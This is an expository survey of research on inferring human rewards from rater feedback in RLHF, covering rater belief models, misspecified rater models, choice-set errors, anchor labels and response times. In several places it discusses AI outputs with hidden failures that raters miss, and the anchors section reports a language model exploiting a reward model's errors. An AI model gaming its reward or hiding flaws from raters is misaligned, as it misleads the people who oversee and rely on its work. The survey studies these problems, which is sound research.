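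### Features instead of whole histories

Lang and Forré assume that people reviewing a long piece of work notice its features, such as whether some code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. They think this is more realistic than assuming that people give a probability to every possible course of events. Their approach also covers raters who see everything but understand only part of it, such as the one who reads the whole answer about South Africa's president and wrongly believes it is accurate.

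Their human belief model has four parts:

- A set of features that matter to the rater.
- The ontology, which gives the true strength of each feature in everything the AI system might do.
- The feature belief function, which gives the strength of each feature that the rater believes is present in each observation.
- The set of reward weights that the analyst considers possible, with one weight for each feature.

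The true value of a piece of work is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight. The rater's score uses the same weights but the strengths the rater believes the features have. The main results assume that the rater reports these scores directly, which gives more information than choices do. An appendix extends these results to choices, with the extra condition that the strengths of all features always add up to the same total.

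The ambiguity now consists of the effects on true values of all permitted weight changes that leave every one of the rater's scores unchanged. There is no ambiguity exactly when none of these weight changes affects the true values, in which case Lang and Forré call the model complete. The model is complete if the true features of anything the system might do are a weighted sum of the features that the rater perceives in the observations. If the analyst allows all possible weights, this condition is also necessary.

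They illustrate this with a rater who scores computer programs on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program contains a vulnerability, but the rater misses it. Because the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the weight the rater gives to vulnerabilities doesn't affect any score, and the analyst can't rule out that the rater likes them.

Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the rater does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the rater still misjudges the other program. Suppose the rater gives 2 to the program whose vulnerability they missed and −3 to an otherwise identical program whose vulnerability they noticed. An analyst who knows which one the rater missed can conclude that the rater deducts 5 points for a vulnerability, and can lower the first program's score by that amount. An analyst who thinks the rater noticed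 both would estimate a deduction of about 2.5.

Raters therefore need to catch each kind of flaw at least some of the time, and the analyst must know when they did.

Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing observations. If we knew that the coding rater considered hidden and visible failures equally bad, we could infer from the 73% that success was worth 1.11 more than either. Lang and Forré similarly use symmetry. Their rater watches a robot hand press a button in a two-by-two grid, but sees it only from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the analyst knows that only button presses can earn reward and that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter to the rater, the model is complete. Without the assumption about orientation, a reward of 1 for one press and −1 for its mirror image would cancel out in every score.

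### Models that cover the true beliefs

An analyst will rarely know exactly which features a rater uses, and Lang and Forré's method does not require this knowledge. They say that one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and rater's scores that the other can produce. They prove that if a model covers the rater's true model and is also complete, then any weights in it that reproduce the rater's scores give the true values.

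A richer model is more likely to cover the truth but less likely to be complete, because its ambiguity is at least as large as that of any model it covers. Suppose the rater thinks only in terms of vulnerabilities, while the analyst's model distinguishes two kinds, each with its own weight. The analyst's model covers the rater's, since the two weights could be equal. But it can't be complete if the rater has noticed only one kind, because the other kind's weight could then be anything.

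Covering holds whenever the same linear map turns the analyst's features into the rater's, both for what is really there and for what the rater believes is there.

This condition suggests a way to build such models using the internal activity of large AI models as the features. The developer would give an AI model what the rater saw and find weights on its internal activity that predict the rater's scores. The developer would then give an AI model the full record and apply the same weights to get the true values.

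The evidence supports only part of this plan. Lang and Forré cite many findings that language models represent human concepts linearly, including work with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. These findings make a translation of the true features plausible, at least for a very capable model.

Translating the rater's mistaken beliefs is harder, and the researchers call it "the most speculative part" of their proposal. If the rater only lacks information, withholding the same information from the AI model may be enough. If the rater also understands less than the model does, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in training.

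The studies Lang and Forré cite on prompting give mixed evidence. In some, researchers could detect from a model's internal activity that a statement was true even when the model's output contradicted it, so a prompt might change what the model writes without changing what it represents. In another, a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed internal activity that helped to predict their brain activity. Lang and Forré report no experiments of their own, so their paper gives a reason to test the approach but doesn't establish that it works.

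### False beliefs about what happens next

Some false beliefs concern the future. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider raters who compare short clips of a system's behaviour and judge them partly by what they expect to happen next. In one example, a robot in a grid can take one step left, towards a wall, or two steps towards a treasure. Each step has a small cost. Most people would prefer the two steps, but a rater who also wants the robot to reach the treasure may prefer the single step if they believe that the robot can walk through the left wall and reappear on the right.

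Their model scores a clip by the reward of its steps plus V, the rater's own estimate of the future from the state where the clip ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The analyst estimates r and V together from the choices, and V doesn't have to be accurate. If the rater believes the passage through the wall exists, the estimated V is high at the left edge, but the estimated reward r doesn't change.

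The separation works because V depends only on the final state. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice depends only on rewards. Choices between clips that end in different states then reveal V.

Marklund and Van Roy take as axioms that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences between complete futures, and that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when the rater prefers the future they imagine following the first clip to the one they imagine following the second. They also assume that the rater uses one fixed picture of how events will unfold, in which the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. They prove that some pair of r and V then fits the rater's preferences between clips, and that in every pair that fits, r ranks complete futures as the rater does. With unlimited comparisons of all clips, the rater need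 only pick the preferred clip more than half the time.

In a test of the method, two simulated raters both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. Although the raters made different choices, the method recovered the same reward from each. When the short clips being compared never ended in the same place, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from clips that ended in the same place, especially when the rater's estimates of the future were large.

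Both simulated raters followed the assumed formula exactly, so the simulation doesn't show that people do. Some raters might instead judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available move, according to their own beliefs about the world. If those beliefs are wrong, none of the three models that Marklund and Van Roy compare recovers the right reward. An analyst would conclude that the rater values walking into the left wall for its own sake.

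Their model also requires the rater to see what happens in the clip. It can't help with the coding assistant, because that rater is uncertain about what has already happened.

### Finding out what the rater believes

Most of these results take the rater's beliefs as given, and the objection is that an analyst has to identify those beliefs too. If the analyst doesn't know that the coding rater believes 90% of good-looking results are real, they can infer even less from the rater's choices. A rater who values success at −9, a hidden failure at 1 and a visible failure at −1 would make the same choices if they believed that only 10% of good-looking results were real.

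Even when we don't know the rater's beliefs, their choices can rule out some rewards. A belief is a probability, so the expected value of a good-looking result must lie between the value of a success and the value of a hidden failure. If β is positive and the rater usually picks good-looking results over visible failures, then a success or a hidden failure must be worth more than a visible failure. We couldn't conclude this if the planner were unknown and unrestricted.

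Lang and Forré concede that some belief model always fits. Such a model needs only one feature, "goodness", whose true strength is the true value and whose believed strength is the rater's score. But an analyst who knew this model would already know the true values, so Lang and Forré argue that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to find out than the values themselves.

This is sometimes realistic. A developer who designs the screen that raters look at knows what the raters saw, though not what they concluded from it. The theorem about small errors means that the developer doesn't need to know raters' beliefs exactly if the ambiguity is zero and the observations lead to clearly different beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy show that the same choices can reveal both goals and expectations when the two affect choices in different ways. Their axioms ensure this difference, so their result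 answers the objection only for raters who satisfy the axioms.

Covering is a less complete answer, because a model can fit the rater's scores well without covering the truth. For example, a rater might dislike vulnerabilities but have missed every one so far. A model in which the rater notices every vulnerability and doesn't mind would fit the scores perfectly, and a developer who relied on it would train a system that isn't penalized for writing insecure code. A single program in which the rater notices a vulnerability could expose the mistake, because it would score lower than the model predicts.

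## What happens when the assumed model of the rater is wrong

Every method for recovering a reward relies on some model of the rater, and no such model is exactly right. Developers therefore need to know whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward.

Suppose a rater without medical training compares answers to health questions. When two answers differ only in medical quality, the better one is worth 2 more to the rater, who judges such pairs with β = 0.25 and picks the better answer 62% of the time. When they differ only in style, the better one is worth 1 more, β is 1, and the rater picks it 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes that β is always 1 infers these gaps:

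| Difference between the answers | True gap | β | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medicine | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Better style | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better medicine, worse style | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

The analyst gets the last row backwards, and a system trained on the inferred reward would sacrifice medical quality for style. The fit doesn't reveal the error, because if the rater adds up the two impressions, they pick the answer with better medicine and worse style 38% of the time, exactly as the fitted model predicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models tend to learn surface features and miss qualities that take reasoning to assess.

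Small mistakes about β have little effect here, though. If the rater's β for medicine were 0.6, the analyst would infer a medical gap of 1.2 and still rank the two answers correctly, because the order flips only when β falls below 0.5. An analyst who corrects for competence but thinks β is 0.3 when it is 0.25 infers a medical gap of 1.67 instead of 2. Two groups of researchers have studied whether small mistakes about the rater cause only small errors in general, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

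### A tiny error in the model and a huge error in the reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) represent the reward by a list of numbers, θ, and assume the analyst picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the assumed model by its KL divergence from the person's true behaviour.

Their Theorem 2 covers tasks with continuous actions, such as deciding how hard to press a pedal. According to the theorem, for any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model error, however small, some pattern of true behaviour produces a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. This behaviour stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, and it makes each observed action the most likely one.

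In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 1 gets more reward from high numbers, and someone with θ near 0 gets more from low ones. The analyst sees a single choice, the number 1, assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, and infers that θ is close to 1. But this person's θ is close to 0, and people with such a low θ are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices. The assumed model is therefore almost right on average, but the analyst happened to see one of the rare choices where it is wrong.

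Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the proof places the quirk on exactly the observed actions. The theorem also doesn't cover a rater who chooses between two answers, since two options leave no tiny interval in which to place a large error.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Their Theorem 3 is the good news. It assumes that the true and assumed models are both strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

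average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

With unlimited data, the reasoning is short:

1. Because of the curvature, moving θ a distance d away from its best-fitting value lowers the average log-probability of the choices by at least cd²/2.
2. At the true θ, the assumed model predicts the choices worse than the true model does, and the shortfall is the model error.
3. No value of θ lets the assumed model predict better than the truth. The move from the best-fitting θ to the true one therefore costs at most the model error, so cd²/2 can't exceed it.

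For a single pair of answers, θ can be the reward gap. Suppose the true gap is 1, the rater's β is 0.8, the analyst assumes it is 1, and the gap is known to lie between −2 and 2. The model error is about 0.004 and c is about 0.09, so the theorem limits the error in the gap to about 0.3. The analyst infers a gap of 0.8, which is off by 0.2.

The guarantee weakens as the rater's competence falls. With the same limits on the gap, c is about 0.105 for a rater with β = 1 and 0.015 for one with β = 0.25, so the same model error allows a squared error seven times as large. If the gap could be any size, c would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee.

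Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is natural in many cases. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample, a small grid where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They then apply the theorem to particular biases. If the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the model error is at most proportional to the difference, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the upper limit on the model error is 167. A model that assigned a 0.7% probability to something a person always does would have an error of 5, so a limit of 167 rules out almost nothing.

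The experiments were more reassuring, because small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward throughout. In one set, simulated people crossed an eight-by-four grid containing lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray, and the people either underestimated that chance or cared too little about later rewards. In another set, they landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander while misjudging its engines or still learning to play.

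Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad that was off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players, then inferred the pad's position using a series of player models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation policy. The closer the player model was to the imitation policy, the more accurate the inferred position.

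In all these tests, the analyst knew everything about the reward except one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A developer who wants to learn what makes an answer good starts with far more unknowns.

Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one θ fits best, and treat identifiability as a separate matter. But the two are hard to separate. The theorem measures model error at the true reward, which the analyst doesn't know. An analyst who has the sign of β wrong, for example, can fit every choice perfectly and have no evidence that the model error is large.

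### The errors a model can absorb

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate count an inferred reward as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Let f be the analyst's model and g the person's true decision rule, both of which turn a reward into behaviour. Suppose that f never assigns the same behaviour to two rewards that rank policies differently, and that f can produce any behaviour that g can. The analyst is then certain to infer a correct reward exactly when

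g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for somebody whose reward differs only in harmless ways.

A wrong β meets this condition, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only kind of error the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates. The true β must be positive and the same in every situation, so our health rater, whose β is 0.25 for medicine and 1 for style, doesn't qualify. For the maximum-entropy model, the only tolerable error is a wrong weight on the bonus for unpredictability.

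Both models tolerate errors of scale for a reason. Skalse and Abate later proved that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward but doesn't change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, then it doesn't depend on the reward at all. Shrinking any reward towards zero leaves the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity it must be the same as the behaviour under zero reward.

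Some developers need only the best policy, not the full ranking. For them, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any rater who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The health rater doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because they pick the better answer only 38% of the time when it has the worse style. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour doesn't work if the rater makes any errors, whether the developer needs the full ranking or only the best policy.

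### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

An analyst might accept a reward that is only approximately right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank policies identically, those at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders, and those at 0.5 are, roughly, unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or the assumed chances of moving between states are wrong by any amount, the analyst can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

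This happens because potential shaping cancels out only under the right discount factor, and the amounts involved can be huge. In a scaled-up version of the earlier park example, entering the park adds 9,000 to the reward and leaving it one step later subtracts 10,000. A walker with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves the same with or without these changes, so an analyst who assumes 0.89 infers the same reward either way. But at 0.89, the changes make the park worth 100 more. The inferred reward can't be close to both possible true rewards, so it must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Mistakes about the dynamics cause similarly serious errors when rewards are like those of the bus passenger who valued on-time arrival at 1,000 and late arrival at −996.

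Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so an analyst may assume the wrong discount factor. The error does no harm if the analyst already knows that only one step in the task carries any reward, because discounting then doesn't affect which policy is best.

The discounting problem doesn't arise when a rater compares two finished answers, because nothing follows the choice. But misestimating how often the rater expects hidden failures creates a problem in preference data much like the one with dynamics.

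### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small errors in the predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. With β = 1, a rater picks A over B 50.5% of the time if they value A more by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if they value B more by 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted rate is enough to confuse the two preferences.

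Such weak preferences might hardly matter, but excluding small rewards doesn't remove them, because large rewards can differ by very little, as with 1,000.02 and 1,000. Excluding small gaps would work better for a single pair of answers. But a near-even split can also occur when the gap is large, if the rater misses an important flaw and β is close to zero.

### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error:

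| True gap (A minus B) | Inferred gap | Squared error | Error in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | None |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | Complete reversal |

Hong and colleagues use squared error, which Skalse and Abate reject because it can be tiny even when two rewards rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist, but they chose one based on θ because the developer may not know where the reward will be used, and some environment can always magnify a small disagreement.

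The papers' other differences are in which rewards they allow and which cases their results must cover. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require a guarantee for every one. Strong log-concavity can't hold in their setting, because shaping changes the reward without changing the probabilities, which makes the curvature in that direction zero. Hong and colleagues consider rewards with a few unknown parameters, exclude this ambiguity, and average over datasets.

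The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible. A nearly right model gives a nearly right reward when the analyst already knows the form of the reward and the choices determine the rest. Otherwise, this isn't guaranteed, though the error may still be small in a particular case. The health example doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues either, because its assumed model isn't nearly right. With the true medical gap of 2, that model predicts that the rater will pick the better answer 88% of the time, but the true figure is 62%.

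### When a known bias helps

If the analyst knows the bias, irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under each of four rewards. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally.

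Identifying one reward out of four equally likely ones takes 1.39 units of information (the natural logarithm of 4). An analyst who knew the driver's planning horizon gained 0.004 units from the seven-step driver, 0.56 from the five-step driver and 0.70 from the three-step driver.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random worlds. With 30 observed steps, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting that was more informative than perfect rationality. They prove that noisy choices can identify the reward completely in cases where a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing. This extends Davidson and Marschak's point that the size of a preference shows only when a person chooses inconsistently.

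The benefit depends on modelling the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, with β = 10, the results could be worse than making no inference. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward isn't much better. In the random worlds, the analyst began with 64 possible rewards, each with a probability of 1.6%, and a wrong model can push the true one far below that.

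Chan and colleagues found that the assumed model of the rater didn't have to be exact. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality, and so was assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness. This doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof about discount factors, because Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a few modest rewards, none of which had the huge offsetting amounts that the proof requires.

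### Misjudging which options the rater considered

A model can describe a person's choices well and still be wrong about what they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

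Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot the best path available to them across a grid with patches of lava. The robot assumed the wrong set of available paths. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that assumed the right set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| The robot's mistake | Could the person take the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
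| Leaves out paths the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds paths the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds paths the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one of these cases, the person had two poor paths and chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set of options that left out the worse path and included several shorter ones with less lava. The person's choice then looked like the worst available, so the robot inferred that they preferred long paths through lava.

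The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the robot's set of paths with the person's turns one mistake into the other. If the person would pick the same path from either set, the harm in one case equals the benefit in the other. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the mistake in the last row less likely, but the peanut example shows that assuming too many isn't always safe.

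Pairwise preference data largely avoid the problem because they record both answers. The problem is more serious when a developer learns from edits or demonstrations, where nobody records what else the person considered.

### Tests and theory for language models

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, used simulated raters to test wrong rater models on small language models. They describe a rater by a probability distribution over ideal answers. A common assumption is that the rater chooses an answer with a chance proportional to its probability in that distribution. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log-probability as the reward.

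Under this assumption, a simulated rater whose ideal sentences were long still chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time, because each extra word lowers a sentence's probability. When Dumoulin and colleagues adjusted the assumed rule for length, a rater with the same ideal chose the short sentence only 5% of the time. A developer who assumed the wrong rule could badly misread how long the rater wanted sentences to be.

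Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on 32,768 comparisons from two simulated raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, while assuming there was only one rater. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater wanted. In a simpler version with coffee temperatures, one rater liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee, and the system learned to serve it lukewarm. The researchers separated the two coffee raters without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed for sentences.

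More recent work examines how departures from the Bradley-Terry model affect the amount of data needed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists cyclic preferences and differences between raters among the known departures. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures a departure by γ, the largest difference between the true choice probabilities and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry ones. According to its theorem, when n answers are compared in random pairs, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as n log n if the model is exact, but as n²/γ² if it isn't. For a fixed γ, going from 100 answers to 1,000 then takes about 100 times as many comparisons, rather than about 15 times as many.

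The paper adds that RLHF can still be useful when the model is inexact. Since γ² is in the denominator, a smaller departure requires more comparisons, so the formula can't measure how far the fitted reward is from the true one. Measuring that requires knowing the true reward, so Chan and colleagues simulated irrational people instead of recruiting real people.

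## Additional measurements that separate reward from competence

Researchers can simulate a rater whose reward they know, but a developer with real raters has to measure something besides their choices. Repeated judgements help separate random errors from stable differences, but they can't separate a mistake the rater makes consistently from something the rater values. Other measurements can help with this, but each relies on its own assumption.

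| Extra data | What it can determine | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | A rater's accuracy, and β if the reward gaps are known | The rater judges other questions equally well |
| Absolute judgements against two thresholds | The mean and spread of each answer's reward | Everyone uses the same thresholds |
| Response times | The size of a reward gap | Larger gaps lead to faster choices |
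| Stated confidence | How likely the rater is to be right on one question | Raters know how often they are wrong |
| Predictions of other raters' answers | The right answer, even when most raters are wrong | Raters know how common each mistake is |

### Questions with known answers

Developers can measure competence most directly by including some pairs whose better answer they already know. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' own "gold label" judgements as one way to validate raters' labels. If the developers also know the reward gaps, as in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, the raters' choices determine β.

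Suppose a rater picks the better answer 62% of the time when the known gap is 1, so β is 0.5. On a new question with no known answer, the same rater picks A over B 73% of the time. If β is still 0.5, the gap is 2. But β may be lower if the new question is harder, in which case the gap is larger than 2. β may even be negative if the rater has a misconception about the subject, and then the rater values B more than A.

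The measurement is therefore reliable only to the extent that β carries over to other questions, and developers mostly have known answers to questions that are easy to check. A rater who gets 95% of arithmetic questions right may do no better than chance at spotting a flaw in a legal argument. Adding more arithmetic questions would only make the estimate of the rater's arithmetic competence more precise.

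A developer can make harder test questions by planting a subtle error in a good answer. The developer then knows which version is better, however hard the error is to find. But planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones that matter. RLHF rewards answers that raters like, so the errors that remain after training will tend to be the ones raters miss. Raters may also take more care if they recognise a test question.

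Known answers work well when competence is constant, as it was in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, where a few gold pairs kept the ranking from coming out reversed.

On questions of value, a rater's score against gold labels measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels. A rater who likes more cautious answers than the designers do will score low without having made a mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* asks whether developers should remove a rater who gives too many unexpected responses, and notes that technical reports often explain such design choices only partly or not at all.

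### Absolute judgements and two thresholds

Comparisons show which of two answers a rater prefers, but not whether either is good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses judgements of single answers to solve an identification problem in Gaussian reward models.

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much the answer's value varies from one judgement to another. The chance of choosing A over B is

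P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Dividing by the square root has the same effect as multiplying by β, so this model lets β vary by pair. Developers like it because it can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that people either love or hate.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't identify these means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, if A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, raters choose A 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers leaves that percentage the same.

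The remedy is to record whether each answer passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". The chance of passing threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s). Applying the inverse of Φ to the two chances gives two numbers, z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂),  r = τ₁ + s × z₁

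Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes them with probabilities 0.841 and 0.5. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. Another answer passes with probabilities 0.691 and 0.5. Its z₁ is 0.5 and its z₂ is 0, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. With only the threshold at 0, we would know that the first answer's mean equals its standard deviation, but both could be 1 or both could be 3.

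The thresholds supply the zero and the unit that comparisons lack, so raters have to share them. Suppose some raters are stricter than others, so that both thresholds shift together from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives the first answer a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, because it treats differences in strictness as disagreement about the answer. If instead all raters share a bias and overrate a long answer by 0.5, its estimated mean rises by 0.5, and nothing in the data shows the error.

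Two probabilities also determine two unknowns exactly, so they can't test whether the normal curve is right. A third threshold could test this. If the curve is right, the first answer should pass a threshold of 2 about 16% of the time.

### How well the anchors worked

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. Preference datasets rarely include judgements of single answers, so the researchers generated these judgements, called "anchor" labels, automatically. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and others came from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better answer on two benchmarks, for two of the datasets and a base model with 3 billion parameters.

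| Training data | Benchmark | Plain Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 61.4% |

The anchors helped a lot on RewardBench, but results were mixed on PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences. Without anchors, the Gaussian model did about as well as plain Bradley-Terry, and its estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation. They also made the reward model more useful for training a small language model. Without them, the language model's quality soon declined because it learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Quality was measured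 by the score from another AI reward model.

It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from solving the identification problem. The anchor labels contain judgements from Skywork or DeepSeek that the comparison models were not trained on, so the anchored models may have improved simply by learning to reproduce these judgements. They would then have learned the errors too. If an AI judge overrates confident answers, the anchor labels for those answers will be too high.

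The labels also differ from the ones in the proof, which come from the same varying judgements as the preferences. Skywork gives each answer a single score, so its labels record whether that score passes the threshold, not how many people would pass the answer. A standard deviation estimated from them may not measure disagreement among people. Labels from several human raters would fit the theory better, but a developer would probably need many of them, because the error bound in the convergence theorem depends on the smaller of the two datasets.

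### Why response times carry information

People tend to choose quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the two seem close. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model. The rater starts undecided and gathers noisy evidence, which on average favours A at a rate equal to the reward gap g. When the total reaches a boundary at +a, the rater chooses A, and when it reaches −a, the rater chooses B. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas:

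P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ag)),  mean response time = a × tanh(ag) / g

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. In this model, a more competent rater is a more cautious one, who waits for more evidence before choosing. The second formula separates explanations that choices can't:

| Reward gap | β | Boundary a | Chance of choosing A | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
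| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 73% | 0.06 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the second rater is four times as fast. The choices determine a × g, and the mean time then determines a.

Response times are especially useful when a rater almost never makes a mistake. With a = 1, a rater picks the better option 99.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 99.97% if it is 4. Telling these gaps apart from choices alone would take thousands of observations, but the mean response time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times makes it grow much more slowly.

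The weak point is the assumption that evidence arrives at a rate equal to the reward gap. A rater who knows little about medicine may gather evidence slowly even when one answer is far better. If evidence arrives at half the assumed rate, the analyst will infer half the true gap. Response times can therefore separate value from caution, but not from skill. A rater who misses a hidden flaw responds like one who finds the answers equally good, and a rater who is sure that Zuma is still president will quickly choose the wrong answer.

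### A theorem with fewer assumptions

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times without assuming a drift-diffusion model. In its model, the rater feels some gap in value between A and B on each occasion and picks A if that gap is positive. The felt gap is the true gap plus an error that averages zero.

If the errors can have any distribution, choices alone don't even show which option the rater values more. Suppose A feels better than B by 1 on 80% of occasions, and B feels better than A by 6 on the rest. The rater usually picks A, but the average gap in favour of A is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the rater values B more.

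Response times can rule this out, because a felt gap of 6 would make the rater choose B very quickly. The theorem states that the rater values A at least as much as B if, for every time t,

p_A × F_A(t) ≥ p_B × F_B(t)

Here p_A is the share of all choices that go to A, and F_A(t) is the fraction of those A choices that the rater makes within time t. The condition requires that A never fall behind B in the running count. Suppose a rater picks A 80 times and B 20 times. If A leads by 10 to 2 after one second and by 45 to 9 after two, and never falls behind, the rater values A at least as much as B. If the 15 fastest choices all went to B, the condition fails and the analyst can't draw a conclusion.

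The proof has three steps:

1. A choice within time t means that the felt gap was at least some size v, and shorter times correspond to larger values of v.
2. The condition therefore means that, for every v, the rater feels a gap of at least v in favour of A at least as often as in favour of B.
3. Adding up the differences between these two frequencies over all values of v gives the average felt gap, so the average can't be negative.

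A larger gap must always lead to a faster choice, and the relationship must be the same for A as for B, but the analyst doesn't need to know how much faster the choice becomes. The errors must also average zero, so if a rater leans towards long answers, under the theorem that lean counts as part of what the rater values.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the condition always gives the right answer for data from a drift-diffusion model or any model with symmetric errors. With symmetric errors, response times can even rank options that the rater never compared. Someone who takes a long time to choose C over A but quickly chooses C over B probably values A more than B. The exact rule compares particular percentiles of the response times, not their averages.

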